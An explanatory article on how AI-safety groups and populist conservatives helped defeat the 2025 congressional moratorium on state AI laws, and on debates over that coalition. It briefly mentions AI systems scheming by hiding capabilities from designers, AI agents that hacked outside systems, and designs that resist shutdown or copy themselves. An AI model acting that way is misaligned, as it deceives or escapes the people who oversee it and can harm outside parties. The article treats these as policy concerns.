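# AI-safety advocates, the populist right and the defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

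## How the moratorium was proposed and defeated

In the spring and summer of 2025, Congress came close to stopping the states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcement into President Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

An unusual mix of groups opposed the moratorium, including Democrats in Congress, trade unions, children's charities, AI-safety groups and the populist right. The AI-safety groups are mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. The populist right is the part of Trump's movement that distrusts large technology companies. Its most vocal opponent of the moratorium was Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the programme *War Room*. The tech right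 supported the moratorium. This group consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who favour fast AI development and few state rules. AI-safety advocates have since argued over whether working with the populists is wise, and much of that argument depends on who did what in those few weeks.

### State laws and the case for one national rule

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress usually preempts by passing a national rule, sometimes as a minimum that states may exceed. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them, which the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, called unprecedented. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the most similar earlier fight was over digital privacy, where states filled a gap left by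 Congress, Republicans in Congress pushed for preemption, and disagreement over preemption then sank the federal privacy bills.

By 2025 states had a fair number of AI laws that a moratorium could suspend. The Markup, citing Stanford researchers, reported 131 regulations in 43 states since 2016. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*, evidently using a looser definition, counted 99 laws in 2024 alone and 61 more by mid-May 2025. Many dealt with everyday uses of AI. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, Utah requires some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts AI copies of a performer's voice.

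Rules for the developers of the most capable models were much rarer. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cited as examples California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act, which was still a bill. So for AI-safety groups, the moratorium mostly threatened laws that had not yet been passed.

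Industry complained that differing state laws were costly and confusing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. The statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* add that small firms suffer most, because they cannot afford lawyers for every state, and that delay helps China. Haykel conceded that preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare start-ups real expense, but he objected to wiping out state protections with no federal substitute. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, answered more bluntly that many other industries already live with different state and local rules.

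### From the House clause to the broadband condition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium in 2024. Its sponsors tried to pass it through budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill through the Senate on a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. But under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that is not really about the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on such objections, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

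Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the House text, section 43201. The section would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI, general laws that treated AI like comparable technologies, and provisions that carried a criminal penalty. Its definition of an automated decision system included any process that uses statistical modelling or data analytics to produce a score or recommendation meant to influence a human decision. Haykel thought this broad enough to endanger parts of ordinary privacy law, such as a Texan's right to opt out of profiling, although laws on state agencies' own use of AI would probably have survived.

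Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in mid-May, in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*, that the clause had surprised even people who follow the industry professionally. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, voted for it, and on 3 June admitted that she had not known the clause was there. She called it a violation of states' rights and said she would vote against the whole bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it. If every other vote stayed the same as in May, her switch would defeat the bill.

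Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the measure in the Senate. To get past the Byrd rule, his version of 5 June made the moratorium a condition of funding. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the federal rural broadband programme, and states that wanted a share had to pause their AI rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, in its issue *The moratorium fight continues*, that the new money was "a fig leaf". A revision on 25 June renamed the ban a "temporary pause", and this text satisfied the parliamentarian, according to the Center for American Progress.

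The amount of money at stake remained in dispute to the end. Cruz's committee described an optional programme worth $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the text put conditions on the entire $42 billion broadband fund. ARI's Doug Calidas explained to Axios (2025) that the administration could enforce those conditions by taking back existing broadband grants and restarting them only for states that agreed to the pause. Neither reading helped the sponsors much, because Cruz's would let a rich state such as California decline the money and keep its laws, leaving the patchwork of state laws in place, while Cantwell's meant that Cruz was threatening poor rural states with the loss of their internet connections.

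### Who opposed it

Republican state officials did the most to make opposition to the moratorium respectable in their party. In early June, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the clause. Forty state attorneys general sent a letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, warning that it would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws from Republican and Democratic legislatures. On 27 June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to the leaders of Congress with 16 other Republican governors. The governors praised the bill and Trump's aim of "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens.

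Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also wrote an open letter. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she did so because Texas had just passed a law to protect children from certain uses of AI. The state's legislature meets every second year, so it could not have repaired the damage from a moratorium until 2027.

Child-safety groups ran much of the public campaign. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) announced a petition that the children's charity had organised with Consumer Reports, ARI and others, with support from Encode, another AI-safety group. Bereaved parents wrote to senators. One was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide. The Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the moratorium on behalf of workers, and the Writers Guild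 of America East and musicians' groups opposed it on behalf of creators. The National Association of Evangelicals and the conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed it. Anthropic lobbied against it more openly than any other leading AI developer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked it in the New York Times.

Few Republican senators openly opposed the moratorium. According to ARI, Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first lawmakers to want the proposal killed outright. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also objected, as did Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had spent years on bills about children's online safety and whose state is home to the country music industry.

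### The five-year compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn struck a deal that cut the pause from ten years to five and listed state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, voice and likeness as exempt. According to a Politico report relayed in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn agreed partly because she thought the deal would improve the chances of her Kids Online Safety Act in Cruz's committee.

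That same evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argued that the exemptions would probably fail. The new text protected the listed laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act would fail this condition because it is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the common law, because a comma separated the condition from the whole list and a body of law as general as the common law would hardly single out AI. Even if a court would accept that narrower reading, companies could still sue to test it. The condition also covered every other "generally applicable" law, including privacy laws that the earlier text might have spared, which is why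 some opponents thought the compromise worse than the original despite its shorter term.

Supporters saw the compromise as a reasonable trade. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the shorter pause and what it considered clearer exemptions. Cruz maintained afterwards that the deal had protected both children and artists. But the wording is hard to defend as protection for either group, because a law written to address a new problem created by AI will always burden AI more than other technology.

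### The last day

On Monday morning the deal looked safe. Nguyen reconstructed what followed in her report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At eight o'clock Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, called Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. The two spent the day urging viewers to call their senators about "AI amnesty", and Davis later said this produced 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. Bannon also called Blackburn and told her that his audience would back her and that she did not have to compromise.

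More than 130 organisations, with Common Sense Media, Encode and ARI listed first, made LawAI's argument about the burden test in a letter to the Senate. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium* referred readers to LawAI's analysis and offered to put them in touch with bereaved parents.

At about six in the evening Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had withdrawn her support. She confirmed it two hours later, saying that the language was "not acceptable" and could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". At nine she filed an amendment with Cantwell, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined them. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate agreed to it after four in the morning by 99 votes to 1 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*,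 2025). The one dissenter was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's wider bill and had just announced his retirement. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

### How far the two camps worked together

AI-safety groups coordinated with Republicans. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, credits ARI with helping to organise the 130-group coalition and the letter from 260 state legislators, gathering 25,000 petitions, and holding a press conference for Republican state lawmakers on 26 June. Encode also worked with groups on the left, joining Demand Progress (2025) and the Tech Oversight Project in tracking senators' votes and mobilising their constituents.

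The evidence suggests that the safety groups worked with Republican officeholders but only in parallel with Bannon and Davis in the populist media. Nguyen describes no joint planning between the groups and the two men, and neither does Transformer, which says the two efforts ran "at the same time". Davis's organisation did not sign the 130-group letter, although some conservative family groups did. Cantwell's office included an interview with Bannon and Davis in the same list of opposition as ARI and Encode, but her staff compiled that list, so it does not show that they worked together. On 30 June both camps were trying to win over Blackburn, the safety groups through the wording of the bill and Bannon and Davis through her voters.

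### What decided it

An amendment to strike fails on a tie, so the opponents needed 51 votes. The 47 Democrats and independents, with Hawley and Paul, made 49, and Blackburn and Collins brought the total to 51. If Johnson was also a firm vote against the moratorium, Blackburn's switch was enough without Collins. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Most of the dispute about causes is therefore about why she changed her mind in a day.

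Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the moratorium's defeat was entirely the work of Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety group, said that events had gone basically as the two men described. His statement is some evidence for their account, since his own group had a claim to the credit. Bannon also knew of Blackburn's decision before her colleagues did, which shows that she was willing to listen to him. But much of the detail comes from Bannon and Davis, who were celebrating their victory, and Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

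Transformer gave more weight to the text. It reported that Blackburn accepted the deal because she believed the exemptions worked, and withdrew when LawAI's analysis, which advocacy groups had pushed to Senate leaders, showed that they probably did not. This is consistent with her public explanation that there were "problems with the language". But Blackburn moved to delete the whole section when she could have asked for a revision. Lack of time may explain that, as may a morning of calls from people who could cause political trouble for a Tennessee Republican or give her political cover. Most likely, the lawyers gave her a reason to withdraw and the populists, backed by the governors, made it politically safe to do so, though nobody outside her office can say how much each mattered.

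The populists probably helped keep Trump from publicly endorsing the compromise, which no safety group could have done. Cruz said that Trump had privately called it "a terrific agreement", and supporters waited through the night for him to say so in public, but he never did. Davis told the Associated Press for *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, against pressure from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Only Davis attests to the effect of those texts, but Trump's public silence is on record, and it left Republican senators free to abandon the compromise.

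Other explanations concern why there was so much opposition. Thierer blamed Republican "animus" towards Big Tech. ARI's president, Brad Carson, blamed the measure's breadth, which threatened so many popular laws that it mobilised people who had little else in common. For the same reason, Transformer thought a moratorium confined to laws like SB 1047, aimed at extreme risks, would probably have passed. Nobody tested that in 2025, but it is consistent with the exemptions Blackburn bargained for, which covered laws on children and artists but not laws on developers of frontier models.

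Most of the 99 votes came after the outcome was settled. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another group that lobbies on AI safety, told Woolf that at around one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Republicans who would have kept the moratorium then had no reason to go on record for an unpopular measure that was going to fail. Cruz, who had written the Senate version, voted to strike it. The 51 or 52 senators ready to vote that way before the collapse are a better measure of the opposition, and even they did not agree on what should come next. Blackburn said after the vote that her objection to blocking the states applied only "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Within days Brett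 Guthrie, who chairs the House committee where the clause began, said he would look for another way to pass preemption.

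## The case for working with the populist right

AI-safety groups now had to decide whether to seek populist conservatives' help in the next fight over preemption. That choice depends largely on why these conservatives oppose the AI industry, since people with different objections may want different laws.

### What populist conservatives have against the industry

Many start from harm to children. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who spent more than twenty years as a teacher and school counsellor, told Woolf it was important that "we don't beta-test on our kids". In September 2025 Matthew Raine told senators that a chatbot had encouraged his sixteen-year-old son Adam to take his own life and had offered to write the suicide note. He and his wife have sued OpenAI, which made the chatbot.

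Others fear for jobs. By May 2026 Bannon had been warning Trump's supporters about mass job losses for more than a year, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also thinks that a few companies are making decisions that belong to the public. In his closing remarks at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025, he said he did not want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, deciding for Americans. Older disputes add to this distrust, such as the one over the visas that technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. Greene and the Republican governors also objected on constitutional grounds that Congress was taking power from the states.

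Religious critics object more to the AI industry's aim than to its conduct. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution, told Woolf that the crux for the right is "man's place in the cosmos". On this view, God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who has worked on *War Room* and wrote a book against transhumanism with a foreword by Bannon, called it blasphemous to build something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God". Some religious critics are milder, such as a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 and wanted AI development to speed up, provided it was done responsibly.

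Only part of this overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI. The religious objection comes closest, because it is also an objection to machines that surpass people. But Allen's objection would remain even if researchers could prove that such a machine would always obey, which would remove most of the safety case against building it. People who distrust the companies will often want outside audits and legal liability, as AI-safety groups do, but they might settle for breaking the companies up, which would not make the models any safer.

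Worry about jobs overlaps with AI-safety concerns when it extends to machines that could do all human work, since those are the systems that safety advocates fear. But a worker who wants protection in one trade needs only a rule for that trade. Child safety overlaps least, because a company can make its chatbot safe for teenagers and still train more dangerous models. States' rights have no bearing on the danger itself, but they matter to AI-safety groups because states such as California and New York were the most likely to pass frontier safety laws.

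### Miller's appeal to national conservatives

*My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) describes an attempt to win these people over. Geoffrey Miller is a conservative psychology professor who also writes on effective altruism forums. He argued that most AI-safety advocates lean left and neglect possible allies on the right, even though Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. He could reach some of those allies at the conference, where about 1,200 people registered, including many administration staff, and Hawley and several of Trump's senior officials spoke.

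Miller began his talk with the risk of extinction. He had found that many people consider it too speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any human, worked as the industry hopes. He told the audience that AI tutors would teach children the values of secular Californian engineers, that permanent unemployment would make every family dependent on the state, and that artificial companions would replace husbands and wives. He compared the systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god.

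Miller also answered the argument that China will build superintelligence if America does not. He thinks the two countries are racing towards a cliff rather than a prize, so neither would gain by cheating on an agreement to stop, because a secret superintelligence would ruin the country that built it too. A global ban could therefore hold once both governments understood the danger. That reasoning is sound, but a government that expects to control what it builds will still have a reason to cheat.

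Miller judged the talk a success based on the questions afterwards and the interest from conservative media, including an interview with Allen. Kaj Sotala, a fellow forum member, had expected to approve of the talk but did not. It had named "Rationalists", the community from which much AI-safety work comes, among those who want to replace religion with superintelligence. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to conclude that they should ignore the people who had worked hardest on AI safety and governance. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma against anyone building superintelligent systems, and that technical safety work often serves to make AI companies look responsible. His version of the alliance is partly directed against other AI-safety advocates, which the wider case for working with conservatives does not require.

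### Votes, demands and sincerity

The wider case rests first on the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Because of it, almost any AI law needs support from both parties, as Solender (2026) pointed out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. If regulating AI became a Democratic cause, Republicans could block it even after losing their majority. Democrats cannot prevent this on their own because, as Allen told Woolf, voters take cues from politicians they already trust. When Trump presents technology executives as the good guys, Allen said, it takes someone like Greene or Blackburn to tell his supporters otherwise.

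Chris MacKenzie of ARI cited the Take It Down Act of 2025 as proof that the parties can still cooperate on AI. The law, which Melania Trump endorsed, aims to stop the spread of sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent. It is a modest precedent because it targets an abuse that hardly anyone defends and requires little of the developers of frontier models.

Supporters of an alliance also argue that partners don't need a common philosophy. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI-safety researchers write, one participant in the argument over the conference was content for conservatives to say "stop building AGI" for whatever reason, while other people did the technical research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The forum post *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* makes the same point more provocatively, calling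 ideological discomfort essential to a broad coalition. It cites Alexei Navalny's work with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin, an example that opponents of such coalitions could also cite.

The populists' sincerity matters too, because partners with their own reasons to campaign will keep going without prompting from the safety groups. Bannon and Allen have kept up their criticism even though Trump's White House favours light regulation, so they are not simply following him. At the conference, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, even urged the right to learn from trade unions about resisting technological change, a message unlikely to please a Republican audience. But someone can sincerely fear AI and still care more about immigration or staying on good terms with Trump.

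### Everyday worries as a way in

A further argument is that people may come to care about extinction risk through more familiar worries about AI. In polling by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in 2026, concludes that catastrophic risk will reach the legislative agenda only alongside more familiar complaints. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". He would have them start with parents worried about their children and people living near new data centres, who share a grievance that companies are changing their lives without asking them. From there it is a short step to the complaint that the companies cannot control what they are building.

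The reasoning behind this advice applies just as well to conservatives whose concerns about AI start with children, work or faith, though much of the advice is about the left and the general public. Transformer's main example of a politician is Bernie Sanders, and it quotes at length Alex McCoy, who manages relations with the left for the advocacy group Humans First.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects the strategy. He fears that a movement which takes up everyone's worries will drop existential risk, and that popular demands such as a halt to data centres will make poor policy and destroy the experts' credibility. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. The polling supports both arguments. Because existential risk ranks last among the worries polled, its advocates need allies to be heard,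 but it is also the easiest issue to trade away, as Blackburn's short-lived deal with Cruz suggests.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The best evidence that populists will support more than child-safety measures is a bill Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few models had passed at the time. Developers of these systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

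The department would test how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. The definition therefore covers the worries of both the populists and the AI-safety groups, and one test programme would serve both. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

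The bill sets no pass mark, which is an important gap. A developer that takes part and supplies what the department asks for may release its system however badly the tests go. Even so, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic AI-safety groups, welcomed the bill in MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe. Testing would at least give the government the knowledge it needs to set a pass mark later.

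The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and a year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems, and he promised another bill to make developers liable for reckless design. The witnesses included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of his party, and the other Republicans on his subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China.

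Jim Banks of Indiana, another senator who spoke at the 2025 conference, went part of the way toward Hawley's position. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026), he urged the administration in June 2026 to consider AI that improves itself without human help, though only within voluntary testing. Hawley's position is therefore good evidence of what a populist will support, but only weak evidence about the party as a whole.

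### The superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human Declaration

Bannon also signed a statement, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Glenn Beck, another conservative broadcaster, signed it too, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star, described Bannon's support as a sign of possible growing unease on the populist right. The statement's demand goes well beyond Hawley's bill, though signing it carried much less political risk for Bannon than a vote does for a senator.

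The institute then tried to build a coalition from its list of names. After several smaller workshops, it invited about 90 people to New Orleans in January 2026, among them church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and conservative commentators. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The organisers left out the AI companies, whose executives had helped launch the institute's 2017 principles, because corporate interests tend to take over such meetings. Allen was surprised at how quickly the participants agreed. 94% of them approved even the least popular item in the final text.

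The result, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), contains 33 principles. Several address loss of control by repeating the demand for a ban on superintelligence, calling for off-switches on powerful systems, and ruling out designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist shutdown. Others would protect children and family life, deny AI legal personhood, and make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration, including Bannon, Bengio and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

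Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, however, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute attached a statement that puts workers at the centre. The institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters found 69% in favour of banning superintelligence until it is proven safe. This suggests that the demand is popular, but gives little indication of how many people would base their vote on it.

Later letters were more specific. In a May 2026 letter organised by Humans First, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. They compared such systems to nuclear materials and aircraft, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Government approval would supply the pass mark that Hawley's bill lacks. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want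 government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon and Toscano among the signatories, together with Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The two camps had worked largely separately when they fought the moratorium.

In September, Toscano's think tank again joined AI-safety groups, writing to the Senate to ask for binding federal standards for advanced AI, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

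### Protectionism or safety?

Critics in the LessWrong debate doubted that national conservatives want AI safety. They thought the movement wanted to protect American jobs and Christian values, as it does on trade and immigration, and would therefore try to keep AI out of certain workplaces, schools and homes. Such rules restrict how people use AI but may leave companies free to develop more capable models. The critics also doubted that nationalists, some of whom want to leave the United Nations, would support joint control of computing power with China.

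One defender counted only two of eleven grievances from the conference as protectionist. He thought several of the others, such as the refusal to let unaccountable companies rule over humanity or to sacrifice everything to beat China, were a fair basis for an alliance. The later documents are better evidence against the charge of protectionism. They propose a ban on superintelligence and government approval of frontier models, which both restrict the companies where AI-safety groups most want restrictions, and someone who wanted only to protect jobs or schools could have asked for much less.

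The doubt about China is harder to answer. Miller did call for treaties in front of a nationalist audience, but none of the declaration's 33 principles mentions an international agreement, and Hawley's bill covers only systems in American commerce.

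## The case against the coalition

In a series of essays in the autumn of 2025, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the most developed argument against relying on the coalition. He started from the premise that signing a declaration is easy and that blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

### Stopping a law and writing one

It was easy to unite child-safety groups and trade unions against the moratorium because it was so broad and offered nothing in return, as Leicht wrote in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. Uniting them behind a new law is harder, because somebody has to decide what goes into it. A union that worries about jobs has no good reason to back a bill on catastrophic risk when it could have a bill on jobs alone.

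Some safety advocates hope to get round this by adding clauses to their partners' bills. A child-safety law might give more power to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, or a jobs law might make developers disclose more about their business. Leicht expects these clauses to be the first to be dropped. If a child-safety bill were close to passing, the industry could offer to stop fighting it in return for the removal of a clause on testing frontier models. The child-safety groups would lose nothing they care about by accepting. Safety advocates could prevent the deal only if they had enough political influence to threaten the bill themselves, and Leicht thinks their influence will shrink over time.

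Leicht agrees that the public's growing worry about AI helps safety advocates against the "accelerationists", his name for people who want fast development and few rules. But it also brings unions, parents' groups and campaign strategists into the argument, and both of the older camps are small next to them. Safety advocates could therefore gain on the accelerationists and still lose influence over the law. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* predicts that the popular case against AI will center on jobs, child safety and dislike of technology companies, leaving people aware that AI carries risks but mistaken about what they are.

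Money makes the problem worse. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed Leading the Future, a super PAC with an initial $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leicht imagined Leading the Future's staff phoning congressional offices with a list of groups to avoid. Few offices would snub a parents' group, because voters would notice, but they could drop a frontier-safety group with little political risk. The super PAC could also attack a single clause in a bill too popular to defeat. The other partners might eventually leave safety groups out of their planning calls to avoid attracting the lobbyists. Leicht doubted that safety donors could fix this with their own super PAC, since they could not protect every lawmaker and many lawmakers would rather keep AI money out of their elections.

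### A deal with the industry side

Leicht concluded that safety advocates and accelerationists should make a deal while both still had influence. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, had just published a draft law, *Be It Enacted*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The draft would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used language models would also have to publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave, including any changes for children.

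In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The disclosure duties would continue after that ban ended. Courts could still apply general law to AI throughout, such as consumer protection and liability for harm.

Leicht thought this offered safety groups too little. California had recently adopted SB 53, which required safety disclosures from frontier developers, and he didn't think it was in much danger. He wanted at least light testing of models before release, or some minimal regulation of the companies that build them. In return, safety groups would accept preemption on several subjects besides frontier safety and refuse to add their partners' demands to the bill. He wanted this done before the 2026 midterms because he expected AI to be more partisan in the next Congress. A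 bill with support from only one party would probably fail in the Senate.

Leicht advised both sides to begin in private. Safety groups with close ties to the coalition could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. This is the least attractive part of the plan. The partners who had helped defeat the moratorium cared more than the safety groups did about the state laws on offer, such as those on chatbots and mental health, and they would have had good reason not to trust a safety group again. Leicht accepted this drawback because he thought that unity alone would not win any laws.

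The idea came up in many private conversations at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for people from both camps, and Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, recalled few who would have turned down such a deal if they could have enacted it themselves. But neither camp trusted the other. Within weeks of the conference, the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence had confirmed many observers' worst fears about safety advocates, and angry posts about Anthropic and SB 53 made others doubt that accelerationists wanted a compromise.

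One reply is that the industry would never agree to strong enough rules. *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a LessWrong post by an organiser who now advises the advocacy group Guardrails Alliance, argues that any rule that meaningfully lowers the risk of extinction will also lower the companies' profits, so the leading developers will not be allies when serious limits on their power are at stake. If this is right, a deal could still have been possible in 2025, but it would have produced only mild rules. Leicht's own minimum was mild, so the disagreement is partly about whether mild federal rules are worth giving up several years of state lawmaking.

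Preemption is also difficult even with goodwill. Bullock (2025) argued in *AI Federalism* that nobody can settle the division of power over AI between the states and the federal government in a single step. Ball cited Bullock's view that preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules, and conceded that they do not agree on the rules for AI.

Leicht's forecast also conflicts with the hope that everyday worries will bring frontier safety onto the agenda. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggested a way to address both kinds of concern together. He would have federal law require developers to be open about their safety practices and submit to audits, with risks to children as one part of what these requirements cover. Sponsors could not easily cut the audits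 from such a law, because the protection of children would depend on them. But Brundage also worries that lawmakers will pass separate laws for separate risks, which is close to what Leicht predicts.

The first half of Leicht's forecast has come true. According to *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), AI was gaining importance to the public faster than any other issue, and caring about it was no longer linked to knowing about it. It is less clear that people who worry about frontier risks have been sidelined. In September 2026 Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would appear at an event with Bannon and Bernie Sanders, so two political figures with mass followings still saw some use in appearing with a researcher.

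### Whether organising spoils the effect

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) had also warned safety advocates not to build a popular movement of their own. It credited the moratorium's defeat to senators' belief that the public opposition was genuine. A few thousand callers matter little as votes, but politicians treat them as a sign of a much wider mood. If a group with an agenda has recruited those callers, they are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. If safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have traced the calls to those groups and dismissed all of them.

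Leicht also argued that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, while useful AI policy changes with the technology, so a movement might keep campaigning for an outdated rule. It could drift towards more popular causes. And research on protest suggests that radical activists can help moderates only when the public sees the two as clearly separate, which is difficult if the same donors fund both. He preferred small groups with a real constituency and a narrow issue. His model was Encode, which had paired its youth advocacy with laws on child sexual abuse material.

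John Sherman answered that no mass movement has ever succeeded without the masses, and that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the danger. Leicht replied that he did not object to people joining the debate, only to cultivating their engagement as a strategy.

His account of 2025 makes the opposition sound more spontaneous than it was, since ARI and *War Room* had each organised part of it. It probably mattered more that Bannon's listeners were plainly his own and that no AI-safety donor had assembled them.

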